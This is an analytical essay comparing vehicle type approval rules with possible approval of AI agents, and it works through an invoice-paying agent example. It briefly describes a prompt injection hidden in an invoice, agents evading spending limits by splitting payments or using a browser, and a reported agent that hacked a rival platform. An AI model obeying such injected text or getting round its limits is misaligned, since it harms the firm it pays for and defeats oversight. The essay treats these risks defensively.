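# Vehicle type approval as a template for approving AI agents

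## How type approval works and why it might apply to AI agents

Under type approval, a public authority reviews a documented vehicle design and tests a few examples, then permits the manufacturer to sell identical vehicles without separate approval for each one. The European Union, Japan and many other countries regulate cars in this way. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal standards and the regulator intervenes afterwards if the declaration is wrong. Both systems were developed for equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. In recent years, regulators have been adapting them to automated driving systems, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

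Few rules besides those for vehicles set out in such detail what a developer must show before its software may act in public without someone checking each move. AI agents pose a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools and permissions so that it can plan and take actions towards a goal, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. Whether the vehicle rules are a usable pattern for agents depends largely on the details of those rules, beginning with what a manufacturer must do to get approval.

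### One approval from start to finish

If a company wants to run driverless shuttles in one district of an EU city, its driving system falls under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation covers three uses of fully automated vehicles: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, running between fixed points on a predefined route, and parking without a driver. The company applies to an approval authority, the public body that grants, extends and withdraws approvals. The authority can rely on a testing organisation, which EU law calls a technical service, for much of the engineering work.

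The application starts with the information document, a numbered form in which the company sets out the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for, such as road type, area, weather and speed. The company also lists the sensors, control units and maps, outlines the software architecture, and explains how the vehicle will stop safely if something breaks and what data it will record. It must affirm that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". Legally, risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but the company may use another measure if it can defend it.

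A much larger file supports the form. The formal documentation package describes the system's functions, components and safety concept, and the authority must keep it available for at least ten years after production ends. The detailed hazard analysis, which is some of the most informative evidence, is confidential and stays with the company. Inspectors may read it, for instance at the company's engineering site.

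The authority also examines the company. The company must run a safety management system, an organisation and set of processes for keeping the driving system safe throughout its life. The processes cover managing requirements, tracking failures, releasing software, collecting data on incidents and holding suppliers to comparable standards. Auditors trained in the industry's functional-safety standards check that staff follow these processes. If the company passes the audit, the authority issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The company cannot get its approval without a valid certificate.

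After reading the file, the authority picks points to check, and the technical service runs the tests or watches the company run them. The shuttle drives on a track and on real roads. Engineers simulate faults in individual units to see how the system responds, and they may test it at the limits of its stated conditions. The authority chooses the combinations of variables such as speed, obstacle and lane curvature. Simulation may add to the physical tests but may not replace them.

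Even so, the authority checks only a sample. Under the European Commission's rules, it makes "targeted spot checks" of the company's safety argument and of whether the company does what its documents describe. The company defines the operational design domain, sets its own acceptance criteria and generates the scenarios that the regulation does not list. An approval of this kind is a judgement on the manufacturer's case, backed by some independent testing, and falls well short of a full examination by the state. The same would be true of a similar approval for AI agents.

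If the authority is satisfied, it issues the type-approval certificate, with its assessment results and the company's operating manual attached. By doing so, it accepts that the remaining risk is low enough for the vehicle to enter service. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime.

The European Union's general law on vehicle approval, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), governs what happens after a vehicle is approved. The approval authority must verify that the vehicles coming out of the factory still match the one it approved. The company must report changes to what it documented. The authority revises the papers for a small change, extends the approval if the change calls for new tests, and requires a new approval if the change is large enough. Market surveillance authorities also check vehicles already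 on sale.

A company can also lose approval for a vehicle that has never had an accident, because of problems in how the company is run. If an authority finds major failings in the safety management system and the company does not address them immediately, the authority must withdraw the three-year certificate. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, that counts as a modification of the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it, and the authority may withdraw those approvals too.

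### Self-certification and the two UN agreements

In the United States, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approval certificates, stickers or labels for vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA has run compliance tests since 1968. NHTSA (2020) restated its longstanding position that the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own testing, and that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that they can undergo those tests. The standard sets the performance a vehicle must reach, and the regulator uses the published test to catch false certifications.

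NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* defends self-certification mostly on grounds of cost and time. It argues that lengthy testing before sale delays new safety technology, while self-certification lets manufacturers bring it to market quickly. That argument is stronger for AI agents than for cars, since developers replace their models far more often than carmakers do. But self-certification works only if there is a standard to certify against and the regulator can obtain the product, test it and order a remedy. It is not obvious that either condition currently holds for agents.

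These systems share technical rules through two international agreements under the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries adopt UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with an approval from one authority can sell in other participating countries without further checks. By November 2026, 23 authorities had uploaded more than 153,000 approvals to a shared database, according to meeting summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

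Parties to the 1998 Agreement agree on the text of a Global Technical Regulation, and each then takes that text through its own legal system. The agreement creates no approvals for them to recognise. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may incorporate all of the text or only parts. If its national process shows that it cannot incorporate the regulation, it sends written notice explaining why. The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 Agreement but not the 1958 one.

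The division between the camps is not strict. Australia is a party to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the same reports, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. Countries can therefore share a text and still regulate differently. The two agreements show that governments can agree on what a manufacturer must demonstrate while disagreeing about who checks it and when. Rules for AI agents could likewise separate what must be demonstrated from who checks it and when.

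### The driving task, and who chooses the destination

All these rules concern a system that performs the "dynamic driving task". The European Commission's 2022 regulation defined this task by dividing what a driver does into three layers. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane or braking for a sudden hazard, happen over milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, judging a gap in traffic or overtaking, take seconds. Strategic functions include scheduling the trip and selecting destinations and waypoints.

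The driving task consists of the operational and tactical functions. The definition expressly excludes the strategic ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) rewrote two of these definitions and removed the time constants. An operational function is now a capability to control the vehicle's motion in real time through small changes in steering, braking and acceleration. A tactical function is now a capability to perceive the surroundings and to plan, decide on and execute manoeuvres. The exclusion of strategic functions did not change.

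So a passenger or transport operator chooses the destination, not the approved system. The regulation also provides for an on-board operator who may change the itinerary but may not drive. This makes the approval authority's job much easier, because it never has to judge whether a journey is a good idea. A shuttle that takes a burglar to a house still meets the terms of its approval if it drives safely and within the speed limit.

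### From Regulation 155 to Regulation 185

The EU published UN Regulations 155 (cybersecurity), 156 (software updates) and 157 (systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input) in its Official Journal on 9 March 2021. The Commission adopted its regulation on fully automated vehicles on 5 August 2022. The EU's small-series scheme capped registrations of these vehicles at 1,500 per type per year. The amendment described above, dated 3 March 2026 and in force since 24 March, added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h, so that the EU could begin to lift the cap for that use.

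On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, in two votes on the same requirements. In the first, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part and unanimously agreed to a UN Regulation, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In the second, thirteen countries voted to add the requirements to the 1998 Agreement as a Global Technical Regulation. The 1958 committee also passed 92 amendments to older regulations, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists as "fitness" amendments. They were needed because many existing rules were written for vehicles with a human driver and driver's controls.

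As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a formal treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do so, the Regulation will count as adopted when that period ends and enter into force the same day. That points to the end of January 2027, and the status list that GlobalAutoRegs summarised in November gives 28 January for most of the batch. A UN official quoted in The Straits Times also expected January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date at roughly one month after the vote. The treaty notice gives the Regulation's number in square brackets, as [185], but working papers from October, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, refer without brackets to UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

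The new texts differ from older vehicle rules. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that they rely less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, in-service monitoring and reporting, and the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs records the representative of the carmakers' international association as saying that the outcome bridged the two agreements and their different certification regimes. The reduced reliance on fixed tests is probably the most encouraging feature for AI agents, because no regulator could list every task that an agent might meet and write a test for each.

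### AI agents and three questions

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent with a fairly definite job. It reads the files of a software project, edits them and runs commands to see whether the result works. Companies offer general-purpose agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, for an open-ended range of tasks. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a December 2026 article in Fortune.

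AI agents resemble automated driving systems more closely than they did a few years ago, because a driving system may now be one large AI model. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of Japan's paper, the concerns are that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. People who work on agents would recognise these concerns.

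The resemblance weakens at the strategic layer. A user who asks an agent to get a refund from an airline sets the destination, much as a passenger does, but the agent chooses the waypoints. It decides whether to look through old email for the receipt, whether to open an account on another site, and perhaps whether to threaten legal action. Many of the ways an agent could do harm lie in these choices, and the vehicle rules contain no requirements for them because they define the driving task to exclude such choices. A narrow agent with a fixed list of permitted steps does seem close to a shuttle on a predefined route, but a general-purpose agent is much less like one.

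It is also somewhat unclear what the "type" would be for an AI agent. In the EU, vehicles belong to one type with regard to their driving system if they share the system's design and the vehicle features that significantly affect its performance. With agents, one company (the developer) often trains the model, another (the deployer) builds it into a service with its own tools and instructions, and the user connects accounts and sets the task. Each can change what the agent can do.

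Vehicle regulators have faced a milder version of this. In October 2026, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency suggested that authorities might approve a driving system separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, separate approval would avoid repeating the assessment for each vehicle type. But the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, one may withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility may become unclear.

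A vehicle requirement could carry over to AI agents if it meets three conditions. A regulator must be able to specify it clearly enough that two competent people would usually agree whether an agent meets it. Someone must be able to check it before release, using evidence that does not rest entirely on the developer's word. Once the agent is in use, an authority must be able to detect breaches and act on them.

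Even for cars, rules can specify a requirement without settling how to check it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom reported in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Enforcement is a separate problem, and it is easier for cars than for AI agents because every vehicle on the road must be registered, whereas nobody registers each running copy of an agent. The EU could cap a vehicle type at 1,500 a year because registration provides a count.

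## Limits on where a system may operate

An automated driving system is approved only for its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in. A shuttle's domain might be the streets of one district, in daylight, without snow.

Most of the other requirements depend on the domain. If a manufacturer leaves snow out of the domain, it has to show that the shuttle detects snow and responds safely, but not that the shuttle can drive in snow.

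### What the vehicle has to recognise

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the domain, but only within the three permitted uses: a predefined area, a predefined route or valet parking. In March 2026 the Commission broadened the parking category, which had covered only cars with a driver's seat and a manual mode, in "predefined parking facilities". It now covers any vehicle with an automated parking feature, within whatever domain the manufacturer has defined for that feature.

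The system must recognise at least seven kinds of condition:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity, including when lamps are on
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category, such as the number of lanes and whether a barrier separates them
- geographical area, where the domain has one

Before it starts, the system checks that the conditions for activation hold. While driving, it must detect when one of them lapses and anticipate leaving the domain, so that a shuttle detects the edge of its district before it reaches the last junction. At the boundary, it stops safely and warns the operator, if there is one.

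Cameras, a rain sensor, a clock and a map can together detect all seven conditions. Several of the conditions stand in for something else. Fog, for example, is on the list because cameras and laser sensors have a shorter range in it. It is hard to measure from inside a moving vehicle how well a system is perceiving the road, but fog is fairly easy to measure, and engineers know roughly how it affects perception. The rule works largely because of this substitution, and there is no obvious equivalent for agents.

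The people who run the service must follow some limits that the sensors do not check. The operating manual must list these restrictions, such as a dedicated lane or a ban on driving in snow. For valet parking, the 2026 amendment adds a process for assessing planned changes to the domain. It also lets a car continue at once if it only appeared to leave the domain, for instance because of a brief error in its position, and then confirms that it is still inside.

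An EU approval also does not entitle a vehicle to use any particular street. In the recitals to the 2022 regulation, the Commission left member states the right to regulate how these vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in local transport, and added that states need not designate any areas, routes or parking facilities. Since the body that approves a vehicle does not decide where it may run, a company can hold a valid approval for a shuttle and have nowhere to operate it.

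The UN working group has had to decide what counts as leaving the domain when a service expands. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft guidance, a new area within the existing conditions might not require a change to the domain if the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. But the manufacturer must amend its safety case if traffic laws or driving habits differ from those the system has already shown it can handle, even if the weather and roads are the same.

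The new UN texts attach the domain to a feature instead of the whole vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the domain as the conditions under which a "feature is designed to operate". A car could have a motorway feature and a parking feature, each with its own domain. The texts do not yet prescribe how to describe a domain, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of unfinished work includes a taxonomy for this purpose.

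ISO 34503, published in 2023, offers a common vocabulary for describing a system's operational design domain. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as road type and junctions), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Without shared terms, one manufacturer's "light rain" may be another's "moderate rain", and an authority cannot compare their files. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) goes further and proposes using the domain to link vehicle regulations that do not otherwise match.

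### Regulation 157 and Mercedes Drive Pilot

The first UN rules for an automated driving system in traffic allowed it to operate only under very narrow conditions. UN Regulation 157, in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a lane and the driver may attend to other things but must take over on request. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways. The speed limit was at first 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised it to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023.

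The road is one of seven conditions for switching the system on. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and be available to take over. There must be no fault that affects safety, the recorder must be working, the surroundings must be suitable, and the system must have passed its self-check. If any of the seven conditions later fails, the system normally immediately asks the driver to take over.

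So the driver is part of the domain, and the car has to monitor whether the driver is available. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed otherwise in the last 30 seconds.

The United Nations text also makes the vague duty to anticipate specific enough for an engineer to implement. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car can stop before the event even if the driver never responds. If the event is unplanned, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a truck, the system must ask as soon as it detects the event.

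The speed limit also varies. The manufacturer declares a maximum speed for ideal conditions, and the system sets a lower maximum based on what its sensors can currently detect.

Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to gain approval under Regulation 157. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved its Drive Pilot system in December 2021, according to Mercedes-Benz (2021). Engineers call this Level 3 automation, which, unlike Level 2, does not require the driver to supervise all the time.

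Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot could at first be used only in heavy or jammed traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Three years later the authority extended the approval to 95 km/h, after TÜV Rheinland (2024) had carried out the tests as technical service. Even then, according to heise online's *Autonomous driving*, the car had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) lists more than 35 sensors and duplicate steering, braking and electrical systems. Under certain conditions, drivers could watch a film on any part of Germany's 13,191 km of Autobahn. The company hoped to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade, a speed the UN rules had already allowed for nearly two years.

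The American version had an even smaller domain. InsideEVs reported that it worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, with readable lane markings.

In 2026 Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, few customers had been willing to pay thousands of euros extra for its rather modest abilities, though the outlet still expected Level 3 to return at some point. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026), a Ukrainian article of 6 November relaying a *Road & Track* interview, later reported that Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which needs no human supervision within its domain. The company does not expect to sell such cars before 2030.

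BMW seems to have made a similar choice. S&P Global Mobility (2026) refers to BMW's "former" Level 3 system and describes a much cheaper supervised replacement that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h.

The new Mercedes system is also supervised. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that it follows a route through city streets as well as along highways, and that selected California owners were due to get it in December 2026. It works on far more roads than Drive Pilot did because the driver remains responsible for its mistakes.

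The reported reasons for the retreat are commercial, so it isn't evidence that Drive Pilot's domain rules failed to keep people safe. But it does show a drawback of those rules, because a domain small enough for a manufacturer to defend before an authority may be too small to attract buyers. A supervised product with a much wider domain can then take the market. I expect the same pressure on AI agents. If only unsupervised agents needed approval, developers could avoid it by adding a confirmation button and calling the user a supervisor.

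### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to read the invoices that arrive in one mailbox and pay them. An accounting-software company has built the agent on another company's model. Its domain could look like this:

| Limit | Value in the example | How software detects the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, queue a payment | A gateway between the model and its tools refuses any other request |
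| Accounts | One payment account, holding at most €15,000 | The bank issues a credential that works for that account only |
| Payees | The firm's 140 existing suppliers, at bank details at least 30 days old | The gateway compares each account number with a register that the agent cannot edit |
| Spending | €2,000 per invoice and €10,000 per day | A counter outside the model blocks any payment that would exceed either limit |
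| Running time | Weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00, and ten minutes per invoice | A clock disables the credential, and a timer ends the run |
| Reversibility | Payments wait until the next working morning, and staff can cancel them | The gateway offers the agent a delayed payment function and no instant one |

A regulator could specify limits like these fairly easily. For example, two competent people would agree that a payment of €2,300 breaks a limit of €2,000. "Reversible" needs a more careful definition, because a bank may be able to recall a payment in theory but rarely succeed in practice. In the table, a payment is reversible only while it is still in the queue, which avoids this problem.

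Checking the limits before release is also easier than for a car. In a car, the system that drives also detects rain, whereas an agent's gateway is separate from the model, so an examiner can test it alone. The examiner replaces the model with a simple script that requests everything forbidden, such as a payment to a stranger, a transfer at midnight or an eleventh payment of €1,000 in one day. If the gateway refuses all these requests, it should also refuse them when the model makes them. The examiner must still look for ways around the gateway, such as a second credential left on the same computer.

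The gateway can also anticipate a boundary. At eight in the morning it adds up the invoices due that day, finds that they come to €12,400, and alerts staff that the agent will reach its daily limit. That resembles a planned event under Regulation 157. A supplier's new bank details are more like an unplanned event, such as roadworks. If the supplier register is briefly offline, the valet-parking rule suggests checking again and continuing once the payee is found on the register.

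These limits also mean that the agent can queue at most €10,000 of wrong payments in one day, and staff have until the next working morning to cancel them. The harm a shuttle can do can't be capped at a sum of money, because it can kill someone without leaving its domain.

Enforcement is harder once an agent is in use, because nothing stops a firm from running it without a gateway. An authority cannot monitor every computer, but the agent needs a bank to make a payment. Banks could issue payment credentials for agents only to approved services, and withdraw them after a breach. Banks would then decide where an approved system may run, somewhat as member states do for shuttles.

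### Permission and competence

Every row of the table limits what the agent is permitted to do, but none covers how well it does the job. If a supplier sends the same €1,400 bill under two invoice numbers, the agent might pay it twice. It might also read a credit note as an invoice, or pay for bricks that never arrived. Each of these payments goes to a known supplier, within the spending limit and during working hours, so the gateway lets it through.

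Vehicle rules use measurable conditions, such as fog, as proxies for whether a system can drive competently. Some similar proxies exist for agents that process invoices. Software can measure a scan's resolution, identify its language, and check whether the lines add up to the total and whether a matching purchase order exists. A regulator could reasonably require the deployer to declare such conditions and to have the gateway send any invoice that falls outside them to a person.

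Limits on which documents an agent may handle have a weaker basis than limits on driving in fog. Engineers understand why fog obscures a camera's view and can estimate by how much. Nobody has a comparable account of which documents will mislead a language model, which may misread a clean one-page invoice after reading a smudged one correctly. A vehicle can use a sensor to detect fog, but asking a model whether it can handle a document is not a reliable substitute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model will produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning that has no necessary connection with the truth.

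The valet-parking rules contain one partial model for this. The manufacturer must state the smallest vulnerable road user that its system can detect, and testers then place an object of that size behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces. A developer could likewise declare the poorest scan or the longest invoice that its agent can handle, and an examiner could test around that limit. The method suits size because a system that detects a small child will usually detect an adult. Invoices can't be ranked by difficulty on a single scale, so passing at the declared limit gives less assurance about the cases within it.

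An attacker can make the problem worse by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, an invoice might include a note in white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that the firm has already confirmed the new account. This fails in the example because the agent cannot edit the supplier register. A dishonest supplier already on the register could have more success, for instance by hiding a note that the firm has agreed to pay a late fee.

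A defaced road sign can also confuse a car, but it cannot change the car's destination, which the passenger or operator sets through a separate channel. An agent receives both its task and its evidence as text, and no detector reliably picks out the sentences that come from someone with no right to give orders. The deployer can instead limit the consequences by having the gateway withhold any tool that sends information out or changes a record once the agent has opened a document from outside the firm. The agent may still be fooled, but it can do less harm without those tools.

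The agent's freedom to choose its own methods creates a different problem. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent. Solution autonomy lets an agent revise its plan as it learns more, recruit other AI systems as assistants and act directly on outside systems. They warn that those assistants may be untrustworthy and that an agent may even break free of constraints that hinder its goal. They cite a report in The Times of 22 July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

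An agent could also get around the limits in the table in less dramatic ways. It might split a €3,800 invoice into two payments of €1,900. The limit in the example therefore applies to each invoice, but the gateway then needs a way to tell that both payments belong to the same one. If the agent also had a web browser, it could log in to the supplier's shop and pay with a stored card, bypassing the payee register, the daily counter and the overnight queue. Including "web browser" in a tool list limits an agent about as little as defining a car's domain as "roads" limits the car. The list has to describe what each tool can bring about, and a narrow agent should have only tools whose effects somebody can write down.

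### What happens with a general-purpose agent

For a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Dots, the user would determine most of the values in the same table. The accounts are those the user has connected, and the payees could be any shop that takes the user's card. Reversibility varies by action, since a shop may accept a return but nobody can unsend an email the recipient has read.

A basic assumption of the vehicle rules is that the manufacturer fixes the domain before the authority approves it, but a user can expand an agent's domain after approval. If the user connects a bank account, for example, the agent's domain becomes larger than the one the authority examined.

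Some limits on permission would still work. Whoever runs the service knows which accounts are connected and can cap daily spending, ask before paying a new recipient, or delay deletions. A regulator could require such limits for every agent, whatever its task, and an examiner could test them with the same kind of script as before.

Defining the operating domain does little to help an authority test a general-purpose agent's competence. An authority that knows a shuttle's district, weather and road types can predict much of what the shuttle will meet, and so work out what to test. It can predict little about what an agent will do from a list of connected accounts, because the same email tool can be used to book a dentist or threaten a landlord. Even with a complete description of the agent's permissions, the authority could have almost no idea which situations to test it in.

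One way around this would be to borrow the UN's idea of a domain for each feature. The developer would divide the agent into features such as purchasing, calendar and email, each with its own limits and tests. However, these features affect one another. An email feature that reads messages from strangers and a purchasing feature may each be safe alone, but together they let a stranger's message lead to a purchase.

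The European Commission's rules on automated parking require the manufacturer to ensure that the parking system interacts safely with any other automated features in the vehicle. A car may have two or three such features. An agent with 40 connectors has 780 pairs of them, not counting chains of three or more. Examiners could perhaps concentrate on the pairs that link untrusted text to money, private data or deletion, but they would then have to approve some combinations and forbid the rest, which would make the product less general than the one people buy now.

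### Limits by level of autonomy

Other proposals would limit how independently an agent acts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents on five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. A consultant answers the agent's questions, and an approver only authorises certain steps. An observer can watch and stop the agent but does little else. The paper treats the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, and suggests certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting.

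The building firm could be an observer for payments under €200 and an approver for the rest. Software can enforce this rule by holding each payment of €200 or more until someone approves it, and an examiner can confirm that the software does this.

But an approver can click without reading the invoice. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp what the AI suggests instead of exercising independent judgement. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is awake and available, whereas a clerk can approve 200 payments in four minutes without any similar check. A deployer could record how long each approval takes, or occasionally insert a false invoice to see whether the clerk catches it. Without some safeguard like these, an approver probably provides little more oversight than an observer.

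A level also needs a domain, meaning the conditions in which it applies. "Level 3" meant little for Drive Pilot without the rest of the description, which limited it to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle. Likewise, a certificate that lets an agent act with only an observer means little until it specifies which accounts and payments it covers.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) breaks agency down into how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. It proposes measuring and adjusting these properties through the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that arise as the model processes text. Regulators could then set a lower ceiling on agency for banking than for research, for example, and an overall ceiling to guard against harm to society at large.

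Measuring persistence inside a model, if it worked, would address a problem that the table does not, because a very persistent agent is more likely to look for a way around a spending limit than one that gives up and asks. But a rain sensor is useful because people have already established what rain does to cameras. A regulator would need similar evidence that a reading inside a model predicts what the agent will do with real tools, and that the reading means the same thing in the next model. The proposal would also do little to prevent ordinary mistakes, since an agent with hardly any persistence can still pay a bill twice.

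### Whether vehicle certification generalises

Reed and colleagues doubt that vehicle rules offer many lessons for regulating AI agents. They observe that where AI controls a physical process, as in a self-driving car, regulation tends to rely on testing and certification before use. Because such regulation is specific to one activity, they write, "general conclusions are hard to draw". Agentic AI is a general-purpose technology that companies customise for particular uses. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, therefore focuses on rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and on the EU's AI Act.

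They make the point briefly and do not examine the vehicle rules in detail. It is plainly right about the content of those rules, since a requirement to detect fog does not help anyone regulate payments. It is also right about Dots, whose activities nobody can list in advance.

The structure of the rule is easier to apply to AI agents than its specific content. A developer or deployer declares the operating conditions, software detects when they no longer hold, the system responds safely, and an outside party tests the boundary. None of these requirements depends on roads, and the invoice agent meets most of them.

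Vehicle regulators started with lane keeping on motorways at 60 km/h. The Commission later added three uses, explaining that its assessment relies heavily on the traffic scenarios relevant to each one. The UN adopted a general regulation only in 2026. The specificity that Reed and colleagues describe may therefore be a reason to start with narrow classes of agent, such as those that pay invoices, and write separate conditions for each.

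Elsewhere in their paper, they argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, which strengthens the case for limits of this kind. An agent can make hundreds of payments before a supervisor reviews them, so a limit that blocks such payments is more useful than a rule that punishes them afterwards.

Reed and colleagues' account of the supply chain is a more serious obstacle than their remark about certification. A carmaker usually knows both what its system can do and where it will be used. With agents, they say, the developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know how they will use it but may not know its limitations. The deployer in between customises the model, often with less technical skill than the developer.

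In the example, the accounting-software company and the building firm can draw up every row of the table themselves, but they will not know which invoices the model tends to misread unless its developer tells them or they run enough tests. An approval would therefore have to name the deployer as the applicant and require the developer to disclose what it knows about the model's failures.

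## Safety cases and scenario tests

Once a manufacturer has declared the system's operational design domain, it has to convince the authority that the system is safe within that domain. It does so with a safety case, which uses arguments to link each safety claim to evidence. Much of the evidence comes from tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation.

A manufacturer might claim that its shuttle will not run over anyone at the pedestrian crossings in its district. Its argument might be that the shuttle detects a person near the kerb from 40 metres away and can stop in 25. The evidence would include detection results from several thousand approaches, braking measurements, and a list of crossings where a parked van could hide a child. An examiner would probably read that list first, because the argument fails at those crossings. The manufacturer needs a different argument for them,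 perhaps that the shuttle slows to walking pace.

The European Commission's comparison with manually driven vehicles applies to each scenario as well as overall, so the system must not raise the risk in any safety-relevant scenario. Otherwise, a shuttle that hits more cyclists than human drivers do when turning right could still pass because it never speeds and so avoids crashes on straight roads.

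Engineers start from a hazard, such as the shuttle moving off with a door open, and trace what in the design could cause it. They also start from a part, such as the door sensor, and trace what happens if it fails. In its spot checks, the authority looks at whether the safety argument is understandable and logical and whether the test plans cover enough scenarios.

### Deriving scenarios from the domain

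A scenario is a sequence or combination of situations used to assess the system. Under the Commission's rules, the manufacturer derives scenarios from the operational design domain by listing what the domain contains, including roads, weather, pedestrians, animals and shopping trolleys. It then works out what each object might do and how the system should respond. For example, if a cyclist is riding in the lane, the vehicle should yield and follow.

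Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, uneventful situations in normal driving. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or weaknesses in the system's abilities, such as low sun dazzling a camera. In failure scenarios, a component of the vehicle or driving system breaks.

To run a scenario, engineers also need specific values. For example, "a cyclist ahead" becomes a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, one metre from the kerb, on a wet road. The manufacturer must support these assumptions with evidence, such as recorded traffic or real accidents. In critical scenarios, the values should not be limited to the worst ones in existing databases, since a worse case could still occur.

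The manufacturer writes most of these scenarios itself, which gives it some freedom to avoid difficult ones. To limit this, the Commission lists scenarios that every manufacturer must use if they can occur in the domain, some with precise thresholds.

### The cut-in rule

Suppose an automated van is doing 90 km/h when a car pulls into its lane at 30 km/h. The van is closing on the car at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second. The time to collision is the gap between them divided by that closing speed. The Commission's rule is that the van must avoid a crash if, when the car is more than 30 cm into the lane, the time to collision is greater than

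v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the van's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time the van needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants are seated and belted, the rule assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. The sum is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres.

While the van brakes, the closing speed falls steadily from v to zero, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2β) metres. Dividing that distance by v gives the first term, v/(2β). Before the brakes start to act, the gap shrinks at full speed, so all of ρ counts. While the braking force builds up, it averages about half its full value, so roughly half of τ counts.

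Hard braking could throw standing passengers to the floor, so for vehicles carrying them the Commission assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² and a build-up time of 0.12 s. The threshold at the same closing speed is then 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. If a car cuts in 50 metres ahead at that closing speed, the formula requires the van to avoid it, but not a bus with standing passengers.

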